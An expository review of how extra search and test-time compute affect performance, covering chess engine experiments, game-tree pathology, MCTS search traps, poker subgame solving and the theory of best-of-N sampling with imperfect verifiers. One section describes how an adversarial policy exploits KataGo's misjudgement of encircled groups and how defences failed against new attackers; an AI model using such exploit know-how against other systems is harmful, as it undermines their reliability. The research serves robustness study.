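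In 1982 Ken Thompson had versions of Belle, then the world-champion chess computer, play each other. They searched to fixed depths of three to eight plies, and each played 20 games against the version one ply deeper. The deeper version gained 246 Elo points per ply on average, or a score of about 80%, and the gain did not shrink at greater depths. If each extra ply takes six times as much compute, which is roughly the best that alpha-beta search achieves in chess, the gain was about 95 points per doubling of compute. A second experiment, with 300 games at depths of four to nine plies, found a gain of 217 points per ply.

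Many researchers had expected diminishing returns, but Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, argues that the early matches were too short to show whether they occurred. If a program scores 75% over 20 games, the 95% confidence interval for its true expected score runs from about 56% to 94%, which corresponds to a lead of about 40 to nearly 480 Elo points. In a 1997 experiment with another program, The Turk, Junghanns and colleagues used 80 games per match and found that the gains even grew at greater depths. They suspected that diminishing returns existed but that the programs' frequent errors and unusually long games concealed them.

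Heinz played Fritz 6, a leading commercial chess program, against itself in seven matches. One side searched one ply deeper than the other, from six plies against five up to twelve against eleven. He estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games, and played between 1,050 and 3,000, using every opening twice with colours reversed. As depth increased, the deeper version won fewer games and drew more, but lost about the same share. The benefit of an extra ply therefore shrank, with 95% statistical confidence, but there was no sign that extra depth made play worse. Haworth later recalculated the results and found even stronger evidence for diminishing returns.

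Chess programs keep changing their choice of move even in deep searches. When Hyatt and Newborn ran the program Crafty on 347 positions in 1997, it switched to a new best move in about 15% to 17% of them at each extra ply from 9 to 14. Heinz found a steady rate of about 15% with his own program in searches up to 16 plies deep. These figures do not measure how often the new move was better.

### What a doubling of time is worth now

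Elo gain per ply is a less useful measure for modern programs because they skip so many moves. According to a reply to jack512 in *Computer Chess Strength*, a discussion on a chess-programming forum, an extra ply adds only about 50 Elo points and often takes less than twice the time. Gain per doubling of time is therefore a better basis for comparison. A doubling of time added 156 points on average in a 1988 experiment with the program TechMate, and a doubling of speed added 109 in a 1994 experiment with Zugzwang.

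*Useful data*, a page of the Stockfish project's wiki, reports much larger tests. Stockfish 14 played Stockfish 17, which is about three years newer, with the same time or with four, six or eight times as much. Each match had more than 70,000 games. Stockfish 17 had either 10 or 60 seconds per game plus a small addition for each move. Some matches used balanced openings and others used openings that favour one side, with each program playing both sides. The last column gives the average gain per doubling between equal time and eight times as much:

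| Stockfish 17's time | Openings | Stockfish 14's Elo lead, equal time | With 4× time | With 8× time | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Unbalanced | −165 | −42 | +18 | 61 |
| 10 seconds | Balanced | −108 | −11 | +15 | 41 |
| 60 seconds | Unbalanced | −164 | −88 | −46 | 39 |
| 60 seconds | Balanced | −72 | −19 | −7 | 21 |

Each increase in time improved the older program's results. By the wiki's estimate, it needs about six times as much time to match the newer program in the 10-second games and 16 times as much in the 60-second games. Better search methods and a better evaluation function thus improved play as much as several doublings of time would have.

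An older test on the same page is closer to Thompson's design. One copy of Stockfish had eight times as much time as the other, and it won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5. That is a lead of 218 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling.

### Why measured gains shrink near perfect play

The measured gain in the table also depends on the openings. In the 60-second games, doubling the time added 39 Elo points from unbalanced openings but only 21 from balanced ones, mainly because balanced openings lead to more draws. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, two nearly perfect players will draw almost every game from a balanced opening. Giving one of them more time then adds almost no Elo points, even if that player finds slightly better moves.

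The Stockfish FAQ says that the draw rate between top engines from balanced openings is close to 100%, especially in longer games. In its example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, the winner won more than nine games for each one it lost, but the draws reduce its lead to about 60 Elo points.

The same effect narrows the rating gap between newer and older versions at longer time controls. In the Computer Chess Index (2026), a website that rates chess engines, Stockfish 15.1 is 456 points above Stockfish 8 in games of about 8 seconds but only 302 points above it in games of 2 minutes 24 seconds.

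To reduce the influence of draws, the Stockfish developers pair games played from the same opening with colours reversed, then compare how many pairs each program wins, counting a 2–0 result twice. By this measure, each doubling of time multiplied Stockfish 14's ratio of won to lost pairs by between four and five in the 10-second games and by between three and four in the 60-second games. The results were similar for both sets of openings. Returns therefore do diminish as time increases, but draws exaggerate the decline considerably.

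### Go and AlphaZero

The gap between searching and not searching is wider in Go. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game entirely by playing against itself. In their 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues rated it at 5,185 Elo points with five seconds of Monte Carlo tree search per move. Without search, when the program played the move its neural network rated most likely, its rating was 3,055. The Elo formula predicts that, with this 2,130-point gap, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the version with search.

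The network alone was still almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. Some of the network's strength came from search during training, because AlphaGo Zero searched before every move in its training games and the network learned to predict the resulting moves.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes how AlphaZero's network guides the search by estimating each position's value and assigning a probability to each possible move. In a 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero's strength rose faster with thinking time than Stockfish's did. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, reported in their 2018 *Science* paper, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It searched about 60,000 positions per second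 to Stockfish's 60 million, and it also won with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

More search reliably improves play only when the rest of the program stays the same. AlphaZero examined far fewer positions than Stockfish, but its network selected them better and evaluated them more accurately.

### Exchanging training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measures how far training can replace search. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He chose Hex because changing the board size changes its difficulty, and its simple rules are easy to program for fast parallel play on a graphics processor. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so he measured Elo ratings relative to its play.

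On a 9 by 9 Hex board, Jones varied the search tree from a single position to 512 positions per move. More search improved play substantially, along an S-shaped curve that levels off near perfect play. Training with ten times as much compute could cut the test-time compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15. A network with 100 times the training would therefore need only about 1/225 of the search. This trade-off ends when the tree is down to a single position, because there is no search left to replace.

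Jones had expected test-time search to need much less compute than training. He suggests as an explanation that search has to find a good move only for the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet.

He also found that, over most of the range, a player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the games. The win rate would be the same if each player drew a quantity of random numbers proportional to its compute and the highest number won, because a player with two of the three draws would have the highest number two-thirds of the time. In this model, players always recognise their best draw, like a best-of-N system with a perfect verifier. Jones says the similarity between the model and his results may be a coincidence, and it is unclear whether it holds in other games.

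### The evaluation function is a proxy

In the middle game, a chess or Go program depends on its evaluation function, which is only a proxy for a position's exact value, so the exact rules of these games don't fully explain these gains.

In recent versions of Stockfish, a score of +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning a fast game against an equally strong copy, although with perfect play the position is either won or not. Stockfish evaluates positions with a small neural network. For Stockfish 19, the latest release, the developers trained this network on hundreds of billions of positions that they had scored with a network from the rival program Leela, so its evaluations partly imitate Leela's estimates.

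Nguyen and Ramanujan tested how well Stockfish 13's evaluation separates winning chess positions from losing ones. They sampled about 100,000 positions from games with random moves and the same number from games with strong moves, then compared the evaluation without search to the result of a 20-ply search, which they used as a stand-in for the truth. The scores of winning and losing positions overlapped, especially in positions from stronger play. The 20-ply search uses the same evaluation function further down the tree, so the comparison is not a fully independent test.

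Access to exact values from endgame tablebases also adds little to Stockfish's strength, and almost nothing in recent versions. In 10-second games, tablebases for endings with up to six pieces added about 16 Elo points to Stockfish 9 but less than 3 to Stockfish 15. Uski's *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* reports a 50,000-game test of Stockfish 17.1 in which the versions with and without tablebases differed by 1.26 points, less than the margin of error.

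The exact rules alone therefore don't explain why search succeeds in chess. A deeper search compares more estimates, so it has more chances to find a position that the evaluation function overrates, much as the best-of-N system in the median example found a well-commented wrong program. On the opponent's turns, the search picks the lowest estimate, so it may pick a position that the function underrates. Researchers have constructed games in which deeper search makes play worse. In chess and Go, something must usually keep these errors from outweighing the benefits of looking further ahead.

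## Why can deeper search make play worse, even under fixed rules?

By 1980, minimax search, which looks ahead and works scores back from the last positions it reaches, was known to improve game programs' play in practice. In *The Nature of Minimax Search*, Beal (1999) describes how he set out that year to calculate how much more reliable the worked-back score was than a direct estimate from the evaluation function. In his simple model it was less reliable, and every extra ply made it worse.

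Dana Nau had independently found the same effect in his 1979 doctoral thesis. He proved that deeper search leads to worse decisions on infinitely many game trees, as long as the search stops before the end of the game. Nau (1983) calls such trees "pathological", and researchers have used the term "game-tree pathology" ever since. Before that, according to Nau's *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, almost everyone believed that searching deeper would generally improve a decision.

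In Beal's model, deeper search makes errors more likely, even though the assumptions look harmless. Every position has the same number of legal moves and is either a win or a loss for the player to move. The evaluation function is usually right, and its few errors fall at random. With two moves per position, each ply of search multiplies the chance of error by about 1.24. With 40 moves, roughly the number in chess, the factor is 2.82, so two plies make the score about eight times as likely to be wrong.

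### A worked example

In a game with two moves in every position and no draws, a position is lost for the player to move if both moves lead to positions the opponent wins, and won otherwise.

Suppose that each position at the last level of the search is a win for the player to move with probability 0.618, independently of the others. One level up, a position with two moves is lost if both lead to positions the opponent wins. This happens with probability 0.618 × 0.618 = 0.382, so the probability of a win is still 0.618. No other probability between 0 and 1 stays the same from level to level.

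Let a be the chance that the program mistakes a won position for a lost one, and b the chance that it mistakes a lost position for a won one. One level up, these become

new b = 1 − (1 − a)²

new a = 0.236b² + 0.764(1 − a)b

The first formula covers lost positions, where both moves lead to a win for the opponent. The program misjudges a lost position if it misjudges either of the two resulting positions.

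The second is about won positions. In 23.6% of them, two moves win, and the program has to misjudge both to miss the win. In the other 76.4%, only one move wins, and the program misses the win when it misjudges that move and judges the losing one correctly.

If a and b both start at 5%, then one level up b rises to 9.75% while a falls to 3.7%. On the next level the higher error rate for lost positions feeds into the won ones, and both rates end up above 7%. The last column of the table gives the chance of playing the losing move when exactly one of the two moves wins. (If both moves look equally good, the program picks one at random.)

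| Levels searched below each move | a | b | Chance of choosing the losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 10.8% | 10.2% | 10.5% |
| 6 | 15.5% | 13.9% | 14.7% |
| 8 | 21.7% | 18.0% | 19.8% |
| 10 | 29.6% | 21.7% | 25.7% |

When the program searches ten levels deep, it evaluates 1,024 positions for each move and blunders about one time in four. If it evaluated only the position right after each move, it would blunder one time in twenty. But if it searched to the end of the game, it would make no errors, because the rules determine the exact result of every final position. Accuracy can therefore fall for many levels as the search deepens, then jump to 100% when the search reaches the end of the game.

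### Lost positions and false wins

Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, trace the growth of errors to positions with no winning move. Suppose again that each evaluation is wrong 5% of the time, and that the program looks one level ahead at two possible moves. If both moves win, it misjudges the position 0.25% of the time. If only one wins, the error rate is 4.75%. If neither wins, the error rate is 9.75%, nearly twice that of evaluating the position directly.

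Looking ahead therefore helps in won positions and hurts in lost ones, where wrongly scoring a single reply as a win is enough to make the program misjudge the position. Any game that both sides can win contains lost positions, so Zuckerman and colleagues argue that every interesting game has "local pathologies", places where a shallower search would be more reliable.

A local pathology need not make the whole search less accurate. Suppose a player is in a lost position because each of the two available moves leaves the opponent with two winning replies. The program misjudges each of the opponent's positions 0.25% of the time, so it misjudges the player's position 0.5% of the time. Two levels of search have cut the error rate from 5% to 0.5%.

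Zuckerman and colleagues also wrote a search program that tracks the estimated error of each score. The program uses a position's direct evaluation when that seems more reliable than the score worked back from deeper positions. In one test on pathological games, it made over 20% more correct decisions than ordinary minimax at a depth of seven. But it needs an estimate of how often its evaluation function is wrong, and it can't use alpha-beta pruning because it has to calculate errors for the positions that pruning would skip.

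### Board splitting

Judea Pearl invented a game that fits the worked example almost exactly. Abramson (2013) describes its rules in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, first presented in 1985. The players start with a large square board covered at random with 1s and 0s. The first player cuts it vertically into equal parts, keeps one and throws the rest away. The second player does the same with horizontal cuts. They take turns until one square remains, and the second player wins if it contains a 1.

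A natural way to evaluate a board is to count its 1s. Nau found that this works fairly well, and better on small boards than on large ones. But on large enough boards, with enough parts per cut, programs that counted 1s made worse decisions when they looked another round ahead.

Abramson kept the game and the minimax procedure the same and changed only the evaluation function, so that it also detects some forced wins. For example, if a row is all 1s, the second player can force a win by always keeping the part containing that row, because the first player's vertical cuts can never remove all its 1s. Abramson played 100 random games at each search depth for several board sizes. The new function produced no pathology in any case where counting 1s had.

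This suggests that the trouble comes from combining minimax with unreliable estimates. Minimax is correct for exact values, but a program that applies it to estimates treats the highest estimate as if it were certain. Abramson calls this kind of calculation "a cardinal sin of statistics".

One alternative to minimax is to treat the scores as probabilities of winning and multiply them. *An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax* (Nau, Purdom and Tzeng, 2013), also from 1985, compared the two methods on 1,600 board-splitting boards, with each method moving first once on every board. At a search depth of eight, one method won both games on 324 boards, and multiplication was the winner on 69% of those. A compromise between the two methods did better still against minimax, with 77%. But the paper also mentions a student's finding that minimax was clearly better than both alternatives in Othello.

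### Why chess mostly escapes

In 1982, Beal concluded that his first model lacked an important feature of real games, where neighbouring positions tend to have the same value. The model had scattered wins and losses at random. A chess player who is a queen ahead is usually still winning after most moves, so a program would have to misjudge all the winning moves to miss the win.

He checked this on chess endings with a king and pawn against a king. All the moves in a position led to the same result in 86% of positions with the pawn on the edge of the board, and in 77% with the pawn on one of the four central files. If values were scattered at random, this would happen in roughly a quarter of positions.

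In the worked example, errors fall as search deepens if 70% of the pairs of neighbouring positions share a value by design and only the rest are random. Starting again from 5%, a falls to 3.4% after two levels and 2.1% after four, while b falls to 3.0% and then 1.7%. Beal calculated that with this much clustering, search reduces errors whatever the number of legal moves.

Another difference is that chess programs use fine-grained scores instead of just "win" or "loss". In 1998, Scheucher and Kaindl found in simulations that deeper search sharply reduced errors when there were many possible scores, although earlier researchers had concluded that finer scores did not prevent pathology. The 2005 paper *Why Minimax Works* likewise offers an explanation that does not rely on neighbouring positions having similar values. However, Nguyen and Ramanujan still found pathology in minimax when they gave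 artificial games fine-grained scores modelled on Stockfish's.

Some lines of play also end early. Pearl calculated that without such endings, an evaluation function would have to become over 50% more accurate with each level of depth to prevent pathology. Most functions don't improve that fast. But a deeper search reaches more checkmates and other finished games, whose exact values can offset errors in the estimates elsewhere. Abramson's forced wins have the same effect in a game where no line ends early.

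The evidence on early endings is mixed. In *Predicting the Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree Searching*, a paper from the same period as Abramson's, Chi and Nau (2013) studied small versions of Kalah, an African game in which players move stones around a board and capture them. Ordinary Kalah ends as soon as one player has no move. When Chi and Nau let play continue instead, minimax did much better against the multiplication method and beat it at five of the six depths tested. Early endings in Kalah therefore went with worse results for minimax. But the experiment compared the two methods at equal depth, so it doesn't show whether either played worse when it searched deeper.

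Evaluations also become more accurate as the end of the game approaches, and a deeper search applies them closer to the end. If this were the only protection, Beal's figures suggest that the error rate would have to fall with each ply by about a fifth when there are two moves per position, and by almost two-thirds when there are 40. Such a large improvement seems unlikely in the middle of a chess game, where a few more plies bring the end hardly any closer. The similarity of values among neighbouring positions therefore seems the more important protection, and it is the most widely accepted explanation according to Zuckerman and colleagues.

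Deeper search can also improve a program's moves while making its scores less accurate, as Sadikov and colleagues found in 2005 in endings with a king and rook against a king. The deeper search shifted all the scores in much the same direction, so their order improved. Beal reports that search sometimes helps even when the evaluation function returns random numbers. This is probably because the highest of many random numbers tends to be larger than the highest of a few, which steers the program towards positions where it has more moves, often an advantage in chess.

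### Pathology in real games

For decades most researchers thought that pathology occurred only in artificial games. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues found pathological situations in two chess endgames, a modified Kalah and the 8-puzzle, in which a single player slides numbered tiles into order (*When is it better not to look ahead?*, 2010).

Zuckerman and colleagues report that between 5.5% and 9.2% of the chess endgame positions were pathological, although deeper search was still better over each endgame as a whole. In the 8-puzzle, 19.7% of positions were pathological. Kalah was the first real game to show pathology consistently throughout play, but only with many possible moves per turn and altered rules. Under the altered rules, players could "move" from an empty pit, never got a second turn, and stopped after a fixed number of moves.

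In simulations, Nau and colleagues found that pathology was worst when positions had many moves, neighbouring positions had dissimilar values and the evaluation function gave few distinct values. Chess has many moves, but the other two conditions usually don't hold. In the endgame results, deeper search improved play on average but made it worse in about one position in fifteen.

### Search traps

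Monte Carlo tree search can overlook a single strong reply because it mostly explores promising moves and averages the results. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) study what they call search traps in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*. A player falls into a level-5 trap, for instance, by making a move that lets the opponent force a win within five plies.

Such traps are common in chess. Ramanujan and colleagues examined the position after 47 plies in each of 200 grandmaster games. In roughly 12% of these positions, the player to move could fall into a trap of level 5 or lower. In Go, where players win by gradually surrounding territory, such sudden endings are very unlikely.

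A minimax search six plies deep always finds a level-5 trap. Ramanujan and colleagues let UCT, the standard form of Monte Carlo tree search, examine the same number of positions. In one position with a level-5 trap, UCT rated the fatal move almost the same as its highest-rated move, at −0.066 and −0.056 on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). UCT identified level-3 traps when it started from the trap itself, but with deeper traps its estimate usually stayed above −0.15, even after it had examined ten times as many positions as minimax needed. With a level-7 trap, it spent nearly 95% of its time on positions more than seven plies ahead.

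The extra search was mostly wasted, but it didn't make the estimates worse, so this is not pathology. The result helps explain why Monte Carlo tree search succeeded in Go years before it did in chess with AlphaZero.

Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether more search can make UCT play worse. They built artificial games with an adjustable parameter called the critical rate. A player in a won position always has at least one winning move, and each of the other moves loses with a probability equal to the critical rate. A winning player therefore has exactly one winning move when the rate is 1 and no losing moves when it is 0.

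For each combination of settings, UCT searched 500 generated games, using between 10 and 100,000 iterations. At a critical rate of 1, its decisions got worse with more search under every setting tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly when positions had many moves and UCT explored widely, and at 0.5 it almost never happened.

At a rate of 1, UCT can go wrong even with a perfect evaluation function. With enough exploration, it visits all moves about equally and builds a tree of even depth. Deep in that tree, the share of won positions is almost the same below the good move as below the bad one, so UCT can no longer tell the moves apart by their averages. The more it searches, the more these deep positions outweigh the shallow ones that would have led it to the right move. Nguyen and Ramanujan's proof requires a very high exploration setting (c of at least 330 for a search of 100 positions, when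 values near 1 are typical), but in their experiments pathology appeared at much lower settings.

It is unknown whether this happens in real games. The researchers used Stockfish to judge positions and estimated that 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled had critical rates above 0.9, so parts of chess resemble the games in which deeper search makes play worse. But chess also has many forgiving positions, and its critical rate changes during a game, whereas their model keeps it fixed. UCT also showed few signs of pathology in Pearl's board-splitting games, where minimax does badly.

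### How an amateur strategy beat KataGo

Search can also fail when an opponent deliberately steers the game towards positions that the program misjudges. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to do this by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. KataGo combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Human amateurs could easily beat the adversary, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

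In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group with a large ring of stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until the ring can no longer be saved. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the attack and used it to beat Go programs without a computer's help.

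More search reduced KataGo's losses to the attacker, but slowly. KataGo lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits per move and 72% with ten million, a setting at which one move can take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. This is not game-tree pathology, because more search did not make KataGo's play worse.

Correlated errors are a plausible explanation. Zuckerman and colleagues point out that an evaluation function that is wrong about one position is often wrong about the positions that follow it. If KataGo's network overrates a ring of stones, it probably does so in thousands of nearby positions too, so averaging over them doesn't remove the mistake. Similarity between neighbouring positions protects chess programs from pathology, but it doesn't correct an error that all the neighbours share.

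KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others. The second alternated between training attackers and training KataGo against them, and the third replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, which won 91% of games against the first defence, 81% against the second and 78% against the third. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the same ring strategy.

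### Poker and hidden information

Unlike a chess program, a poker program needs to know how the players reached a position to analyse it. The right play depends on which cards the opponent is likely to hold, and that depends on what the opponent would have done with other cards.

Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a coin game in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017). A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only the first player sees it. She can sell it, gaining 50 cents if it landed heads and losing 50 cents if tails. If she plays instead, the second player has to guess how it landed. She loses a dollar if he guesses right and wins a dollar if he guesses wrong.

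If he guesses heads with probability q, playing earns her an average of 1 − 2q dollars if the coin landed heads and 2q − 1 if it landed tails. His best choice is q = 0.25, which makes playing worth exactly as much to her as selling, whichever way the coin landed, and she makes nothing on average. If he always guesses heads, she sells on heads, plays on tails, and earns 75 cents on average.

Now suppose his program analyses only the part of the game after she has chosen to play. The right answer depends on the value of selling, which that part doesn't include. If selling gained her 50 cents with tails and cost her 50 cents with heads, he should guess heads 75% of the time, yet the guessing part of the game would be exactly the same. He therefore can't work out the right answer from that part alone, however much compute he uses.

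Poker programs usually start from a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and then refine the part they have reached. Suppose the blueprint has the second player guess heads 30% of the time, which costs him 5 cents per game against a perfect opponent, and predicts that the first player plays slightly more often with heads than with tails. A program that treats this prediction as correct and solves the guessing part exactly will always guess heads. That is the best reply to the predicted opponent, but the extra computation has made the strategy far more exploitable, because a real opponent who notices can now win 75 cents per game instead of 5.

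Safe subgame solving prevents this by requiring that, whatever the opponent holds, the new strategy not let her earn more than she could against the blueprint. In the example, she could earn 50 cents with heads by selling, and could limit her loss to 40 cents with tails by playing. The new strategy must therefore satisfy 1 − 2q ≤ 0.50 and 2q − 1 ≤ −0.40, so q has to lie between 0.25 and 0.30. Every value in this range below 0.30 improves on the blueprint. The guarantee depends on having the correct values for what the opponent could earn, and in large games the program has to estimate them. Brown and Sandholm also found that solving without this requirement did surprisingly well in most of their test games, though it has no such guarantee.

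In 2017, their program Libratus used safe subgame solving to beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands. Brown, by then at OpenAI, said in a 2024 TED AI talk that giving a poker program 20 seconds of computation per hand improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. This is his own estimate for one game, and nobody has trained the larger model to check it.

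## What does theory predict when the verifier is only a proxy?

Minimax can go wrong because it treats estimates as exact values. Sampling answers from a language model and using an imperfect verifier to pick one carries a similar risk. The mathematics is easiest when the verifier only passes or fails each answer.

### The accuracy of an accepted answer

Suppose a system uses rejection sampling, drawing answers until one passes the verifier, and each answer is correct with probability p. The verifier's true-positive rate T is the share of correct answers that pass, and its false-positive rate F is the share of wrong answers that pass. A perfect verifier has T = 1 and F = 0.

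Each attempt has a probability Tp of being correct and passing, and a probability F(1 − p) of being wrong and passing. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is therefore

accuracy = Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p))

A fairly good verifier might have T = 0.9 and F = 0.05. On a question with p = 0.2, 1,000 attempts produce on average 200 correct answers, of which 180 pass, and 800 wrong ones, of which 40 pass. So 180 of the 220 accepted answers, or 82%, are correct. On a harder question with p = 0.01, only 9 correct answers pass, along with about 50 wrong ones, so just 15% of accepted answers are correct.

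The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so a larger budget makes it more likely that some answer passes but does not make that answer more likely to be correct. On the hard question, the system needs 17 attempts on average before it accepts an answer, and the answer it accepts is wrong 85% of the time. To reach 99% accuracy there with the same T, the verifier would have to let through no more than about one wrong answer in 11,000.

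The verifier is still useful on the hard question, since without it the model would be right 1% of the time. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, reach the same ceiling by a different route, treating selection as a problem of moving probability from the model's usual answers to the correct ones. Their result implies that, compared with a single unchecked answer, the verifier raises accuracy by

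p(1 − p)(T − F) / (Tp + F(1 − p))

This is 62 percentage points on the easier question and 14 on the harder one. If T equals F, the verifier passes right and wrong answers equally often, so the gain is zero at any budget.

T and F depend on both the question and the model. For example, the three unit tests for the median program have a high F if the model often writes programs that fail only on lists of even length, but may have a low F if it usually makes other mistakes. A verifier's average error rate on a benchmark can therefore be misleading about any one question.

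Reducing false positives raises the ceiling. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) prove that it also improves best-of-N for every N of two or more, though only for a toy model that is right half the time. In their system, a small language model uses a code interpreter to throw out answers with arithmetic errors before it scores the rest.

### Why a peak appears when questions differ

Suppose again that a correct program saves the user 20 minutes, a wrong one wastes 60, and no program costs nothing. If s is the chance that an attempt passes and A is the accuracy of an accepted answer, the expected benefit of allowing up to N attempts is

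(1 − (1 − s)^N) × (20A − 60(1 − A)) minutes

The first factor is the chance that at least one program passes, which rises with N. The second is the average benefit of an accepted program, which does not depend on N. On any one question, the expected benefit therefore rises with every attempt if A is above 75% and falls if A is below 75%. With the verifier above, an accepted program gains the user an average of 5.5 minutes on the easier question and loses the user an average of 48 minutes on the harder one.

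A peak appears when a system receives both kinds of question and cannot tell them apart. The table shows the expected results for 100 questions, 90 with p = 0.2 and 10 with p = 0.01.

| Attempts allowed | Correct programs | Wrong programs | No program | Minutes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3 | 4.1 | 79.6 | 80 |
| 4 | 46.7 | 12.1 | 41.2 | 207 |
| 8 | 64.1 | 17.4 | 18.5 | 241 |
| 16 | 73.2 | 21.3 | 5.5 | 187 |
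| 64 | 75.1 | 24.7 | 0.2 | 24 |

The benefit peaks at eight attempts and then almost disappears. Easy questions mostly get an accepted program early, so later attempts go increasingly to hard questions, where most accepted programs are wrong. Hard questions are a tenth of the total but a third of those still without an accepted program after eight attempts. A program accepted on the first attempt is correct 80% of the time, compared with 74% on the ninth and 48% on the twentieth.

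The best number of attempts depends heavily on the mix of questions. With 20 hard questions instead of 10, it is three, and with nine or more the user would do better without the system.

The number of correct programs never falls in the table, so a benchmark that counts only correct answers would show steady improvement. The peak comes from the penalty for errors. Including the cost of compute would move the peak to an even smaller budget. Stroebl and colleagues looked for such a peak in HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

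The same reasoning applies to a single question of unknown difficulty. For a user who thinks there is a 10% chance that the question is hard, the expected gains are those in the table divided by 100. Each rejected attempt is evidence that the question is hard, so it makes the next acceptance less trustworthy.

### Marks and thresholds

Many verifiers give a mark instead of a verdict. A system can turn marks into verdicts by accepting only answers above some threshold, and each threshold has its own T and F. The graph of T against F for all thresholds is the verifier's ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic"). Here is an invented verifier that marks answers out of ten, on a question with p = 0.2:

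| Lowest mark accepted | T | F | Average attempts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 95% | 40% | 2 | 37% |
| 7 | 80% | 10% | 4 | 67% |
| 9 | 40% | 2% | 10 | 83% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.5% | 42 | 83% |

A stricter threshold uses more compute because the system rejects more answers. Raising it from 9 to 10 quadruples the compute here without improving the results.

In *ROC-n-reroll* (ICLR 2026), Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that accuracy on a single question depends only on p and the ROC curve. For a given p, the accuracy of rejection sampling increases with the ratio T/F, which is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the point on the ROC curve for the chosen threshold.

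If the curve is concave, meaning that it never gets flatter toward the origin, a stricter threshold never lowers T/F, so more compute never lowers accuracy. Concavity also means that a higher mark is always at least as good a sign of correctness as a lower one. Dorner and colleagues prove that, under the same condition, the accuracy of best-of-N never falls as N grows. When answers are either right or wrong, overoptimisation on a single question therefore requires a verifier whose higher marks are sometimes a worse sign of correctness than its lower ones.

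The slope of the curve at the origin sets the limit. If the slope there is m, both methods approach an accuracy of

mp / (mp + 1 − p)

as compute grows. In the example m is 20, because an answer that gets full marks is 20 times as common among the correct answers as among the wrong ones, and the limit is 83%. If the strictest threshold accepts some correct answers and no wrong ones, the limit is 100%.

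### Why small budgets do not predict large ones

The limit depends on the few answers with the very highest marks, and a small budget reveals little about them. Consider three verifiers that all have the T and F in the table for thresholds up to 9 but differ in who gets a 10. Verifier A is the one in the table. Verifier B gives a 10 to 2% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, perhaps because it overrates a rare, polished kind of mistake. Verifier C gives a 10 to 10% of correct answers and to no wrong ones. With p = 0.2, the accuracy of best-of-N is:

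| Verifier | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 79% | 83% | 83% |
| B | 55% | 73% | 50% | 33% |
| C | 55% | 83% | 97% | 100% |

With five samples, the verifiers are almost indistinguishable, but with a hundred, one is nearly always right and another is right only half the time. Dorner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Without further assumptions, results up to any given budget are compatible with an eventual accuracy of 0% or 100%. This holds exactly for rejection sampling and to within any margin for best-of-N. Assuming that the accuracy curve is concave rules out a decline, but if accuracy under rejection sampling is still rising, it could either stop rising immediately or climb to 100%.

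A common summary of a verifier's quality has the same weakness. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher mark than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. It completely determines how much a second sample helps, since going from one sample to best-of-2 adds

p(1 − p)(2 × area − 1)

to accuracy. All three verifiers have an area of about 0.90, so each gains just under 13 percentage points from a second sample. But the highest marks contribute almost nothing to the area, and these decide what happens with hundreds of samples.

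The theory also predicts that, with a concave curve, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples, because it stops as soon as it has a good answer and can use more samples on runs that start badly. In the first table of marks, it reaches 67% with about four attempts on average, while best-of-5 reaches only 55%. This advantage vanishes as budgets grow, and best-of-N is more practical in two ways, since the amount of compute is fixed in advance and the samples can all run at once.

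### Tests on mathematics questions

Dorner and colleagues tested these predictions using Qwen3 and Llama models to write the answers and to mark them. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH500, which has 500 harder problems. The verifier reasoned about each answer before giving it a mark from 0 to 10, and in most tests the final score was the average of five marks.

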